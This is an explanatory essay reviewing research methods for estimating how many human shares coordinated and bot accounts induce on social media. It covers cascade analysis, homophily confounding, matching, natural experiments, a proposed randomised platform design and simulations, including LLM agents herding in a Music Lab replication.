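Suppose a coordinated account retweets a post, and 20 of its followers retweet it within an hour. The rebuilt cascade may place all 20 directly below that account. If none of them would have shared the post otherwise, the account induced at least 20 shares. But people tend to follow accounts that share their interests, so all 20 might have found and retweeted the post anyway. The account would then have induced no shares, and the cascade would look the same.

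Coordinated accounts that act quickly and often are particularly likely to get too much credit. Under the usual rule, an account that retweets just before a burst of genuine interest becomes the apparent source for any of its followers who join in, even if the burst came from a television debate or the platform's recommendations.

Rebuilt cascades can also understate the influence of coordinated accounts. A fake account with no followers can still raise a post's retweet count, and the higher count may impress readers or lift the post in the ranking. People who share the post as a result will appear below whichever earlier sharers they follow, or remain unconnected. Because the fake account will have nobody below it, it will seem to have had no influence. Rebuilt cascades are therefore badly suited to measuring the effect of popularity cues.

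Even a correct link doesn't show whether a person copied someone else's share or was only exposed to the post through it. If Dev did retweet from Carla, he may have taken her retweet as a recommendation, or he may just have seen the post because of it. Estimating how many shares an account caused requires causal designs.

### Comparing coordinated accounts with the best placement

The number of people below coordinated accounts in a cascade is hard to interpret because it depends on the cascade's size and shape. Five people would be a large share of a cascade of ten accounts but a tiny share of one with 5,000. Di Marco and colleagues therefore compare the count with the highest count that the same number of accounts could have had from any positions in that cascade.

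They define influence as the number of ordinary accounts directly below coordinated ones. The influence ratio is

ρ = observed influence / best possible influence

and a ratio of 1 means that no other placement would have done better.

One of their examples is a cascade of ten accounts. A is the author, and only B shares directly from A. C, D and E share from B. F, G and H share from C, while I and J share from D. Suppose three of the ten accounts are coordinated:

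| Coordinated accounts | Ordinary accounts directly below them | Influence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, E and F | I, J | 2 | 0.33 |
| B, C and I | D, E, F, G, H | 5 | 0.83 |
| B, C and D | E, F, G, H, I, J | 6 | 1 |
| A, C and D | B, F, G, H, I, J | 6 | 1 |

C and D are valuable positions because several accounts share from them. In the third row, B is directly above C and D but gets no credit for them, because C and D are also coordinated accounts. Under this measure, coordinated accounts therefore get no credit for sharing one another's posts.

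A computer could check all 120 ways to choose three accounts from ten, but there are far too many ways to choose 20 from 1,000 to check them all. Di Marco and colleagues instead work up from the bottom of the tree. For each account, they calculate the best result in the branch below it for every possible number of coordinated accounts, once assuming that the account itself is coordinated and once assuming that it isn't.

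In the example, C's branch can contribute at most 3, if C is coordinated, and D's at most 2. If B is ordinary, two coordinated accounts in its branch can so achieve 5. Making B coordinated as well adds E, for a total of 6. Making A coordinated instead adds B, which also gives 6. The calculation remains manageable in large cascades because each branch needs to be solved only once.

Di Marco and colleagues applied the ratio to 4,116 of the UK cascades, leaving out those with fewer than 15 accounts and those containing a connected group of more than 4,000. High ratios occurred mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts. The ratio fell to about 0.1 in larger cascades with more coordinated accounts, meaning that these accounts typically achieved about 10 per cent of the best possible influence.

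This low figure may partly result from how the data were selected. Cinelli and colleagues kept only tweets whose authors were not coordinated, but the best possible placement can put a coordinated account in the author's position. Suppose 80 people retweet directly from an author, one of them is coordinated, and eight others retweet from that account. Its influence is 8, but it would have been 80 in the author's place, so its ratio is 0.1. If no other retweeter had more than eight people below them, the account did as well as any retweeter could.

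The ratio also excludes anyone more than one step below a coordinated account. If one ordinary person shares from the account and starts a chain of 1,000 further shares, the account's influence is still 1.

### Simulated spread in state-backed campaigns

Di Marco and colleagues also studied accounts that a platform had removed for taking part in state-backed operations. They had data on who had retweeted whom over time, but not on how each post spread, so they simulated how a new message might spread. All the coordinated accounts start with the message, and each account that receives it has one chance to pass it to each account that had previously retweeted that account. In the main analysis, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3.

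They ran the simulation 20 times for each network and compared the results with those from two other sets of starting accounts of the same size. One set was chosen at random. The other came from the densest part of the network, which they found by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest connections. Researchers often use this method to identify accounts that are well placed to spread information.

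Coordinated accounts usually reached more of the network than randomly chosen accounts. They also reached more of it than accounts from the network's densest part in most of the Iranian campaigns and in those linked to Ecuador and Cuba, but generally less in the Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns. The number of coordinated accounts didn't explain these differences (correlation 0.14, p = 0.61).

A group that outperforms the densest part of a network may not hold the best possible positions. Accounts in the densest part are often connected to one another, so their audiences overlap, and a more scattered group may reach more people. The scattered group's advantage depends on the simulation's assumption of simple contagion, since overlapping audiences can help complex contagion spread.

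To check whether the contrast with the UK election came from the different methods, Di Marco and colleagues built a tree from each state-backed network and calculated its influence ratio. Most ratios were high, except in some very small trees. The researchers suggest that the UK campaign may have been less effective or that the labelling method may have missed some important accounts. The data may also favour the state-backed accounts, because its compilers started with those accounts and then added ordinary users who had posted about the same topics.

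The simulated reach depends on a transmission rate that Di Marco and colleagues assumed. Suppose ten people have retweeted a coordinated account, and a different ten people have retweeted each of them. At a rate of 0.3, a new message reaches an average of 3 people in the first group and 9 in the second, for a total of 12. At a rate of 0.01, the total is 0.11, even though the account's position in the network is the same.

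Di Marco and colleagues tried rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that the comparison between coordinated, central and random accounts changed little. This makes their conclusions about position more reliable, but the results still estimate what they call "structural diffusion potential" rather than actual sharing.

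## Separating copying from other causes of sharing

One of an operator's bots shares a post at 9:00, and Maya, who follows the bot, shares it at 9:10. Her share has at least five possible explanations, and the bots caused it in only two of them.

| Why Maya shared the post | Did she copy the bots? | Did the operation induce her share? |
|---|---|---|
| The bots made it look popular or important | Yes | Yes |
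| The bots brought it to her screen, and she liked it | No | Yes |
| She has the same interests as the accounts she follows | No | No |
| A televised debate at 8:55 prompted both her and the bots | No | No |
| The operator picked a post that was already spreading | No | No |

Copying and other causes of sharing can leave the same record. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian might jump because Joey inspires him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that is falling down. Restraining Joey would help keep Ian from jumping only if Joey's example was the reason. Similarly, deleting a bot reduces human sharing only if the bot was causing some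 of it.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats homophily and shared surroundings as separate problems. A researcher who knew every way Maya resembles the accounts she follows could still overlook the debate.

### Dividing up 10,000 shares

Suppose a post has 10,000 shares, 2,000 from coordinated accounts and 8,000 from human users. If 6,500 of the human shares would have happened anyway, the coordinated accounts induced the other 1,500, or 0.75 per coordinated share. Including their own 2,000, they are responsible for 3,500 of the displayed shares.

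Crediting the coordinated accounts with every human share would give 4 induced shares per coordinated share, more than five times the correct figure. Even if the estimate of the 6,500 baseline shares is only 10 per cent too high or too low, the estimate of induced sharing will be 850 or 2,150, an error of 43 per cent. The percentage error grows as the real effect shrinks. If the operation had induced only 100 of the human shares, a 10 per cent error in the baseline would be almost eight times as large as the effect.

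These figures also assume that the researcher has labelled the coordinated accounts correctly, which classifiers often fail to do.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski showed that even unlimited data on what people do may not reveal whether they influence one another. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. An observer who knew nothing about optics couldn't tell whether the person moves the image, the image moves the person, or something else moves both.

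The algebra is short. In a simplified version of the model in Manski (1991), *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, each person's sharing rate depends on their own interest and on what their group does:

sharing rate = own interest + β × group's average sharing rate

Here β is the strength of the group's influence, and zero means none. Averaging over the whole group gives

group's average sharing rate = average interest / (1 − β)

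Suppose everyone in a community is equally interested in a cause and shares 20 per cent of the posts about it. Interest alone could produce that rate, but so could an interest of 10 per cent with β at 0.5, or 5 per cent with β at 0.75. More data from the same community won't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same behaviour.

A researcher can make progress in separating copying from shared interest if interest varies within groups and average interest varies between them. Suppose two people each have an interest of 10 per cent, but the average interest is 10 per cent in the first person's group and 20 per cent in the second's. If β is 0.5, the first person shares 20 per cent of posts and the second 30 per cent. If β is zero, both share 10 per cent. But this comparison works only if the researcher has measured interest well, nothing else has affected one group more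 than the other, and the researcher knows which people each user pays attention to. Manski proves that researchers can't infer who belongs to whose group from data on behaviour alone. This is a serious obstacle to studying a platform with a ranked feed without access to the platform's records.

Bots can make it easier to separate copying from other causes of sharing. A bot that posts on a fixed schedule isn't reacting to the people around it, so at least their influence on the bot is ruled out. However, many operators watch what is popular and adjust their targets.

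### When like-minded people follow each other

Shalizi and Thomas prove that even when researchers know who shared first, they can mistake homophily for copying if a trait missing from the data affects both whom people follow and what they share.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Half of all users are enthusiasts for some cause and each shares a given post about it with probability 0.5, while the other half each share it with probability 0.1. Nobody copies anyone else, and 80 per cent of the accounts people follow belong to their own group.

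If someone shares the post, there is an 83 per cent chance that they are an enthusiast. A given follower of theirs then has a 70 per cent chance of being an enthusiast and a 38 per cent chance of sharing the post. If the first person doesn't share it, the follower's chance of sharing it is 27 per cent. A researcher who couldn't see who the enthusiasts were would find that people share more often after an account they follow has done so, even though no one is influencing anyone else.

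Some researchers had hoped to get around this by using one-way ties, which are common on Twitter. If Dev follows Carla but she doesn't follow him, copying should make his behaviour track hers more closely than hers tracks his. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on 5,000 simulated networks of 400 people, with a hidden trait and no influence between people. About 77 per cent of the networks still showed a difference in the direction expected from copying.

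The best remedy is to measure the hidden trait, or at least the part of it that affects sharing or following. Where that isn't possible, Manski recommends looking for limits on the effect instead of a single estimate, as do Shalizi and Thomas. For the post with 10,000 shares, if the operation discouraged nobody from sharing, induced sharing must lie between zero and 8,000. If 3,000 people shared the post before the first coordinated account did, the upper limit falls to 5,000. This range is still wide, but it requires much weaker assumptions than a precise figure would.

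### Matched controls

Matching is the most common way to deal with homophily. The researcher pairs each person who saw others do something with a similar person who didn't see it, and compares what the two do next.

In *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how Yahoo! Go, a mobile service, spread among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger after the service launched in July 2007. They had 46 measures of each user and their network, including location, type of phone and the kinds of pages the user read. They matched each user who had a friend on the service with a user who had no such friend but, judging by these measures, was equally likely to have one.

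In the first two-week comparison, people with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as the users they were matched with. For people with four or more adopter friends, the naive estimate was seven times as large as the matched one. Aral and colleagues reported an overestimate of 300 to 700 per cent, apparently meaning that naive estimates were three to seven times as large as they should have been.

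Scaling up the results from the matched pairs gives an estimate of how many people would have adopted anyway. If 300 people with adopter friends adopt the service and 100 of their matches do too, then a third of the 300 would presumably have adopted without those friends. By this estimate, homophily explained just over half of all adoptions by people with adopter friends. The remaining 49.8 per cent is an upper limit on influence, because friends may also be alike in ways that the 46 measures missed.

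The naive estimates were furthest off soon after the launch and among large clusters of adopters, because early adopters were especially similar to one another. The same error could affect research on coordinated accounts, which also tend to act early and within like-minded communities. Friends often adopted within a day or two of each other, but homophily explained much of this, so close timing was not reliable evidence of copying. The size of the correction may not apply to bots, though, because people choose their friends differently from the strangers they follow.

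### Checking matching against an experiment

Aral and colleagues could not tell how much homophily their matching had missed. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, could check because Facebook had run an experiment on the same behaviour. For a small, random selection of users and links, Facebook had withheld the stories telling a user that a friend had shared the link. Users who saw such a story shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time, compared with 0.019 per cent when Facebook withheld it, so seeing the story made users 6.8 times as likely to share.

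Eckles and Bakshy then tried to reproduce this figure without the experiment's control group, using ordinary records of people who hadn't seen a friend share the link.

| Method | Times as likely to share after seeing a friend's share |
|---|---|
| Experiment | 6.8 |
| Ordinary records, no adjustment | 28.5 |
| Adjusted for age and gender | 22 |
| Also adjusted for past sharing from the same website | 8.9 |
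| Adjusted for all 3,719 available measures | 7.4 |

Adjusting for age and gender barely reduced the error, while adjusting for a single measure of what people had shared before removed most of it. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, likewise found that matching people on preferences inferred from their past choices reduced the estimated influence of peers more than matching on other characteristics. This is encouraging for studies of people who regularly share political news, but less so for studies of a campaign built around a new hashtag, because nobody has a record of sharing it.

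How much the error matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Out of every 100,000 people who saw a friend's share on Facebook, 130 shared the link, and 111 of them did so because of what they had seen. An estimate from the unadjusted records would be 126, only 13 per cent too high, even though the ratio of 28.5 is more than four times the true one. The count is nearly right because hardly anyone would have shared these links without seeing a friend's share.

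The unadjusted records put the rate of sharing without exposure at about a quarter of its true value. For a popular post with 6,500 human shares that would have happened anyway and 1,500 induced shares, the same error would lower the first estimate to about 1,550 and raise the second to about 6,450.

The experiment measured the combined effect of copying and exposure, because people who never saw the story often wouldn't have known about the link. So it is a good model for measuring induced sharing but not for isolating the bandwagon effect.

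Researchers can match posts as well as people, which helps if operators choose posts that are already spreading. Suppose the posts they boost would have averaged 6,500 human shares without help, while other posts average 2,000. If the boosted posts average 8,000, comparing them with other posts suggests a gain of 6,000, four times the true gain of 1,500. Comparing each boosted post with an unboosted one that had grown just as fast before the first coordinated account arrived would remove much of this error. The match must use only information from before that moment, because the operation may have affected anything later. An operator who recognises a promising post from its wording may still have information that the researcher lacks.

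### Climate activists who replied to bots

In *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, Li, Vásárhelyi and Vedres (2024) combined matching with a comparison over time. They collected 201,010 tweets about protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion, posted between 18 November and 10 December 2019. From these they selected 303 people who had replied to or quoted a bot, and 184 people with similar profiles who hadn't. They compared both groups' tweets about the protests in the 30 days before and after the encounter.

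This method, known as difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. If exposed users went from 1 tweet a day to 1.8 and the others from 1 to 1.3, the estimated effect would be 0.5 tweets a day. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the bots, though they don't have to start at the same level.

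People tweeted more after encountering "astroturf" bots, which imitate grassroots political support, and less after encountering other bots. Li and colleagues estimate that about two encounters with astroturf bots produced one extra tweet. People's tweets also became more negative, whichever type of bot they had encountered, but there was no detectable change in how many supported the protests.

The main weakness is that people chose to reply. Someone who decides to argue with a stranger about a protest may be getting more involved in the subject that week, and would have tweeted more even if the stranger had been human. Li and colleagues matched users on figures such as their number of followers and tweets, which are poor measures of this growing interest. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes slow changes a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a sudden burst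 of interest on the day of the reply.

The bot labels add more doubt, since the researchers' method classified 48 per cent of accounts as bots. The result also can't be used to estimate how much sharing each coordinated share induces, because people talk with bots much less often than they see bots' retweets, and the extra tweets didn't necessarily pass on anything the bot had posted.

### Why deleting the bots is not enough

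Another approach is to remove the bots from the data and recompute how far a post spread. This needs no comparison group and takes only a few lines of code, but it does not measure induced sharing.

If a researcher deletes only the bots' own shares, the post's count falls from 10,000 to 8,000. This removes the direct inflation but none of the sharing the bots induced in other users.

The researcher could also delete everyone below the bots in the sharing cascade, as Shao and colleagues in effect did when they removed accounts from their retweet network. If 5,000 people appear below the coordinated accounts, deleting them all gives an estimate of 2.5 induced shares per coordinated share. This is more than three times the true figure of 0.75, because many of these people would have seen the post elsewhere. On a ranked feed, another post or another copy of the same one would have replaced the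 bot's share.

This calculation can also be too low, since bots that work through counts or trending lists may have nobody below them in the cascade.

Both versions keep the recorded decisions of everyone who remains and assume that those people would have acted the same way. But they made those decisions while looking at counts and rankings that the bots had changed. A researcher who recomputes the network can't tell what they would have done with different information without also modeling how people respond.

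### Estimating what each share triggers

A self-exciting point process is one such model. Seismologists use it for earthquakes, which make further earthquakes more likely for a while. Applied to sharing, it assumes that each share temporarily raises the rate of later ones:

rate of human shares = background rate + boost from earlier bot shares + boost from earlier human shares

The boosts fade with time. Software finds the background rate and the boosts that best fit the recorded times, and the researcher can use these to work out how many further shares each share triggered on average.

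Suppose each bot share directly triggers 0.1 human shares, and each human share triggers 0.6 more. The 0.1 leads to 0.06 further shares, those lead to 0.036, and so on. The total per bot share is

0.1 × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …) = 0.1 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

At that rate, 2,000 bot shares would cause 500 human ones. Most of those would come from people reacting to other people, so the total depends heavily on how many more shares each human share triggers. If that number were 0.8 instead of 0.6, the total would double to 0.5 human shares per bot share.

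In 2018 the computer scientist Savvas Zannettou and colleagues used a model of this kind to study how news links spread across Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. They estimated that Russian troll accounts had only a minor influence, except on the spread of stories from the Russian state outlet RT. The exception could mean the trolls were good at promoting RT, but they and RT's regular readers may also have posted the same stories soon after publication.

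The model can't separate these explanations unless its background rate captures the outside causes. Suppose people normally share posts about a candidate 10 times an hour, and a debate raises this to 210 for one hour. If 50 bots react in the first minute, a model with a constant background will attribute most of the extra 200 shares to the bots and the chains they seem to have started. Letting the background vary helps, but a background that varies too freely will also absorb the real effect of copying. Homophily causes similar errors, since like-minded people who share one after another look as if they are triggering each other.

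Li and colleagues faced this problem in another part of their study, with a different timing model. They counted bot and human tweets in five-minute intervals during four bursts of discussion. In three bursts, earlier bot activity predicted later human activity, even after they adjusted for retweets of major news outlets. But bots can react to an event in seconds, while people may take half an hour to hear about it, so bot tweets could predict human tweets even if nobody had seen them. The estimated coefficients for the three bursts were 0.54, 3.37 and 57.89. Read causally, the largest would mean that one bot tweet led to about 58 human ones, which seems implausible.

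*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* tries to classify each person's action as spontaneous, simple contagion or complex contagion, using only what that person and their contacts did. This information was generally enough in simulations, although accuracy varied with the strength of the contagion. However, researchers decide which causes a simulation includes, while real records may also reflect debates, ranking changes and operators who choose their posts carefully.

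### Hashtags that trended artificially

A natural experiment is an event outside the researcher's control that changes one cause and leaves the others more or less alone. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) studies a natural experiment in which campaigns forced hashtags onto Twitter's trending list. Because these hashtags trended through organised effort, the effect of the list is easier to separate from the effect of news than it is for ordinary hashtags, which usually trend because something has happened.

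In Turkey, attackers controlled tens of thousands of real people's hacked accounts. The accounts posted a hashtag at the same time, along with random Turkish words, and deleted the tweets within seconds. Twitter's software still registered the surge, so the hashtag trended even though hardly any of the tweets remained. One study examined 418 such hashtags from July 2019, many of which promoted gambling sites or made political appeals. In India, organisers linked to the governing BJP used WhatsApp groups to give volunteers pre-written tweets and a time to post them. Of 75 such campaigns during the 2019 election, 62 trended nationally.

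Schlessinger and colleagues first removed the tweets the campaigns had planted. They then divided the remaining users by whether they followed someone who had already used the hashtag, and assumed that those who didn't had found it on the trending list. If the number of tweets from that group jumps at the moment the hashtag begins to trend, the list is the likely cause.

Trending raised the number of new tweets by 60 to 130 per cent, but this was only about one extra tweet a minute because there had been so few before. The effect faded quickly, and even a full hour of it would have added only about 60 tweets, compared with a median of 693 per hashtag in Turkey and 5,268 in India. Reaching the top ten had no clear effect beyond that of reaching the top 50.

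This is some of the best evidence that manipulated popularity induces human posts on a real platform, though sometimes only a small number. It probably understates the effect in India, where the BJP's main account had 17.4 million followers by 2022. Once such an account used a hashtag, the researchers assumed that all its followers had learned about the hashtag from that account, so none of them could count towards the effect of trending. In India, the researchers also knew only roughly when each hashtag began to trend.

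Other errors could make the estimate too high. Twitter's ranked feed may have shown people the hashtag even if they followed nobody who had used it. In Turkey, some people may have seen the attackers' tweets before they disappeared.

The extra tweets weren't necessarily supportive, since people often add a trending hashtag to unrelated posts to get attention. The study doesn't separate copying from exposure, because people who see a hashtag on the trending list also learn that it is popular. It also leaves out people who only liked or retweeted something after seeing the trend.

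The list did help campaigns reach new communities. In India, users who apparently found a hashtag on the list introduced it to about 40 per cent of their followers, compared with about 20 per cent for users who found it through accounts they followed. A modest number of tweets from users who found the hashtag on the list could therefore matter more to an operator than the same number from existing supporters.

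### Twitter's 2022 interface change

A change that disables bots could show what they had been contributing. *Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), a preliminary draft, applies this idea to Twitter, where the programming interface that lets software read and post tweets was disrupted after Elon Musk bought the company. Outages began in November 2022, and Twitter announced the end of free access in February 2023.

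Singh estimated what share of the accounts that liked or retweeted each of 382 members of Congress were bots. The average was 11 per cent. Before the disruption, follower numbers moved in parallel for politicians with many bots and those with few. Afterwards, those with many bots lost followers relative to the rest. This did not happen on Facebook or Instagram, which suggests that the cause was specific to Twitter.

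News coverage also fell after November 2022. Singh compares a politician at 6 per cent bots, who appeared in 0.32 fewer online articles a day, with one at 20 per cent, who appeared in 1.55 fewer. In the draft, Singh multiplies the larger figure by 441 days to get 682 missing articles, but the effect of having more bots is the difference between the two politicians, about 1.22 articles a day or roughly 540 in total. That would still be large, since the average politician appeared in about five articles a day. The decline was nearly three times as steep on low-quality news sites as on high-quality ones, and mentions on the main television news channels also fell.

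If bots caused this, they can influence journalists as well as other users, and a study that counts only shares would miss that influence. But the midterm elections took place on 8 November 2022, three weeks before Singh's "after" period began. In Singh's data, politicians in close races had about 4.5 percentage points more bot activity. Reporters pay less attention to close races once the election is over, so coverage of these politicians would probably have fallen anyway. Singh's adjustments remove permanent differences between politicians and changes that affected everyone equally, but not a steeper fall in coverage for those in close races.

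The Facebook and Instagram comparison doesn't solve this, because it covers followers, not news. Even for followers, it doesn't fully settle the question. Democrats had more bot activity than Republicans in these data, but many users also left Twitter after Musk's takeover. If those users were mostly Democrats, Democratic politicians would have lost followers on Twitter but not elsewhere. Also, a bot that loses access to the interface can't follow new accounts, but its existing follows remain, so an outright fall in followers needs a further explanation, such as Twitter deleting the bots.

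Running the same comparison around the 2018 midterms would be a useful test. If coverage of politicians in close races fell just as much that year, when the interface did not change, the bots probably contributed little to the drop.

### Takedowns and ranking changes

When a platform removes a coordinated network, researchers can compare the posts the network had been promoting with similar posts it hadn't. This works best if the timing of the removal is unrelated to public interest in the subject. But a platform may act just before an election or after a newspaper has exposed the network, and either event could change how much people share.

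Researchers who study a takedown also measure what happens when fake accounts are removed, which may differ from what would have happened if the accounts had never arrived. In the earlier riot example, removing the fake participant after everyone had joined had no effect, so a researcher who studied only the removal would wrongly conclude that the fake participant had been harmless.

A sudden change to a ranking system can separate the effect of exposure from that of copying if the displayed counts stay the same. If a platform stopped using purchased likes to rank posts but still displayed them, any fall in human shares would be due to lost exposure. But platforms often change several things at once and seldom publish the exact dates.

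### A randomised design

The cleanest way to measure induced sharing would be for a platform to randomise its own response to coordinated accounts. After identifying a network, it would randomly divide the posts the network was promoting into two groups, count the network's shares for one group and silently cancel them for the other. The groups would then be similar in appeal, audience and exposure to outside events. The operator's choice of promising posts wouldn't bias the comparison, because both groups would contain them.

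The platform could vary two things separately, namely whether coordinated shares raise the displayed count, and whether they bring the post to more people through ranking and followers' feeds. Shares by ordinary users would count as usual throughout. With invented results that match the earlier example, the four groups might look like this:

| Coordinated shares raise the displayed count | Coordinated shares increase exposure | Average human shares |
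|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6,500 |
| Yes | No | 6,900 |
| No | Yes | 7,300 |
| Yes | Yes | 8,000 |

The total effect is 1,500 human shares per post. Of these, the higher count alone adds 400 through copying, and exposure alone adds 800. The remaining 300 occur only when more people see the post and it also looks more popular.

Such an experiment would need many posts, because a few posts collect most of the shares. If the standard deviation is three times the average of 6,500 shares, a standard calculation gives about 2,700 posts per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 1,500 shares. Detecting the 400 shares due to copying alone would take about 38,000 posts per group. The platform could use fewer posts if it adjusted for how fast each one was spreading before the coordinated accounts arrived.

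Posts also compete for attention, so a boosted post may gain shares at the expense of a post in another group. The platform could check for this by also randomising whole topics or regions and counting all human sharing within them. This would also show whether fake popularity reduces overall activity, as inverting the chart did in Music Lab.

Deliberately leaving fake engagement in place raises an ethical problem, although platforms already leave much of it up for weeks. A milder version of the experiment would cancel the network's shares immediately for a random half of posts and a few hours later for the rest. It would measure only the effect of those hours, which may matter most to an operator.

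The platform would have to finalize its list of coordinated accounts before looking at the results. It would also need to log every time a post appeared on someone's screen, along with the count displayed and why the post was shown. For the groups with reduced exposure, it would need to record when a coordinated share would otherwise have shown someone the post, much as Facebook logged the stories it withheld in the experiment that Eckles and Bakshy used. It would also have to track copies that people upload separately, since the original post's count doesn't include them.

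## Simulated platforms and groups of AI agents

Outside researchers can't run a randomised experiment inside a real platform, but they can build an artificial one and run it with and without planted accounts. Everything else stays the same, so the run without planted accounts gives them H₀ exactly. But they have to decide how the simulated users behave. Some researchers write a few simple rules, while others leave the decisions to language models.

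### Planted accounts in a rule-based network

Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, simulated a network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts from June 2017, which followed an average of about 180 others. They added about 500 fake accounts to this network.

When a simulated user acts, there is a 50 per cent chance that they post something new. Otherwise they reshare one of the 15 latest messages in their feed. The chance of picking a particular message is proportional to

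appeal × number of shares by accounts the user follows × recency

Each message also has a quality between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect whether people share it. Ordinary users mostly post high-quality messages, and fake accounts post only messages of quality zero. The researchers measured the average quality of the messages in ordinary users' feeds and compared it with the average in the same network without fake accounts.

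| Tactic | Chance that a user follows any given fake account | Average quality, compared with no fake accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration (gaining followers) | 10% | Less than 50% |
| Flooding (sharing each message 64 times) | 1% | Less than 70% |
| Deception (giving every message maximum appeal) | 1% | About 70% |
| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

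Truong and colleagues conclude that infiltration does the most harm. But the 10 per cent setting gives the operator a large advantage. Each fake account has about 1,000 followers, over five times as many as the average real account, and about 22 per cent of the accounts each person follows are fake. A rough calculation suggests that even if people reshared messages from their feeds at random, about 36 per cent of the messages they saw would come from fake accounts. The rest of the fall in quality presumably comes from the rule that favours messages with more shares.

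Under that rule, simulated users respond to popularity far more strongly than people did on mock feeds. If 15 messages in a feed are equally appealing and recent, and 14 have one share each while a fake account has shared the fifteenth 64 times, a user who reshares something will pick the fifteenth 82 per cent of the time. Without the extra shares, the figure would be about 7 per cent. In Epstein and colleagues' formula, raising the displayed count from 1 to 64 increases the probability of sharing by only about 40 per cent, and even that extrapolates beyond most of their data. The simulated rule also represents a ranking system that promotes popular posts, so it needn't match the effect of copying alone. Because the rule is built into the simulation, the results can't be evidence that popularity attracts shares.

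Simulated users also reshare at a fixed rate, whatever is in their feeds. Fake accounts can change which messages these users share, but not how often they share. The simulation is therefore useful for studying competition for attention, but not for estimating how much additional human activity an operation causes.

Its most surprising result is that fake accounts did less damage when they concentrated on gaining popular users as followers than when they gained followers at random. The low-quality messages crowded into the same feeds, where they competed with each other, and most other users saw fewer of them. This result depends partly on the assumption of simple contagion. Under complex contagion, fake accounts could do more damage by concentrating on one community.

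The simulation also records who sees each message, which platforms rarely disclose. Messages typically had about ten times as many viewers as resharers. When the number of reshares doubled, the number of viewers rose by about 74 per cent for messages from fake accounts and about 47 per cent for those from ordinary users. The number of reshares is therefore a poor guide to how many people an operation reached, even if nobody has inflated the count.

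### One bot and a recommender

A bot can also influence people who never see its posts, because recommendation software learns from the behaviour of all users. In *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022) simulated 100 agents with opinions between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is neutral and the extremes represent certainty for one side or the other. Opinions started around 0.5, and the single bot had an opinion of 0.8.

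At each step, the recommender predicts which opinions an agent will engage with and shows it those. Agents are more likely to engage with opinions that are close to their own or far from neutral. If they engage, they update their opinion by Bayes' rule, so agreement makes them more confident. With full trust, an agent at 0.7 that engaged with another at 0.7 would move to about 0.84. The researchers set trust much lower, so each update is smaller.

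The simulation ran 100 times with the bot and 100 times without it, using the same random numbers in both conditions. The bot shifted the average opinion, and nearly every agent became more extreme, including those that had no direct contact with it. The recommender had learned from the bot's behaviour to predict more engagement with extreme opinions, so it showed them to everyone. Direct contact with the bot was rare but possible, despite the paper's title.

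The agents never see how popular an opinion is, so this is not a bandwagon effect. The result depends on the assumptions that extreme opinions attract engagement and that agreement increases confidence. It also depends on scale. One bot among 100 users supplies a noticeable part of the recommender's data, but on a platform with ten million users, an operator would need about 100,000 equally active bots to supply the same proportion. Still, an analysis of reconstructed sharing cascades would miss this kind of influence, because the people affected may have no link to the bot.

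### Music Lab with AI agents

Language models let researchers simulate users without writing a rule for how those users respond to popularity. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent was a separate request to a model, with an assigned age, gender, country and taste in music.

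Each agent saw the titles of 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one to others. For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents and 16 worlds of 720 agents each. Agents in the 16 worlds saw how many times earlier agents had recommended each song, while those in the independent world did not. The titles appeared in random order in eight of the 16 worlds ("weak influence") and with the most recommended songs first in the other eight ("strong influence"). All counts started at zero, and every recommendation counted came from an agent in that world.

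To measure how far the choices in a world departed from independent ones, Hashemi and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is a song's share of recommendations in that world, q is its share in the independent world, and the sum covers all 48 songs. If the two sets of shares are identical, D is zero. The average for the AI worlds was about nine times the figure for the original human experiment under weak influence, and about four times under strong influence.

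For small shifts in market share, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a divergence nine times as large doesn't mean that the agents copied nine times as much. If two songs each have half the market in the independent world, a shift to 55 and 45 per cent gives a divergence of 0.005, while a shift to 65 and 35 per cent gives 0.046. The second shift is three times as large, but its divergence is about nine times as large.

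The results for unpredictability, which increases in direct proportion to the differences between worlds, were more moderate. Unpredictability was more than twice the human level for ordinary models, but only modestly above it for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Under strong influence, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

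Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's popularity in a world with counts. The first two columns of figures show how strongly that popularity correlated with the song's popularity in the independent world. The last two show how well the first 30 participants' choices predicted those of everyone who came later.

| Participants | Independent choices, weak influence | Independent choices, strong influence | First 30, weak influence | First 30, strong influence |
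|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
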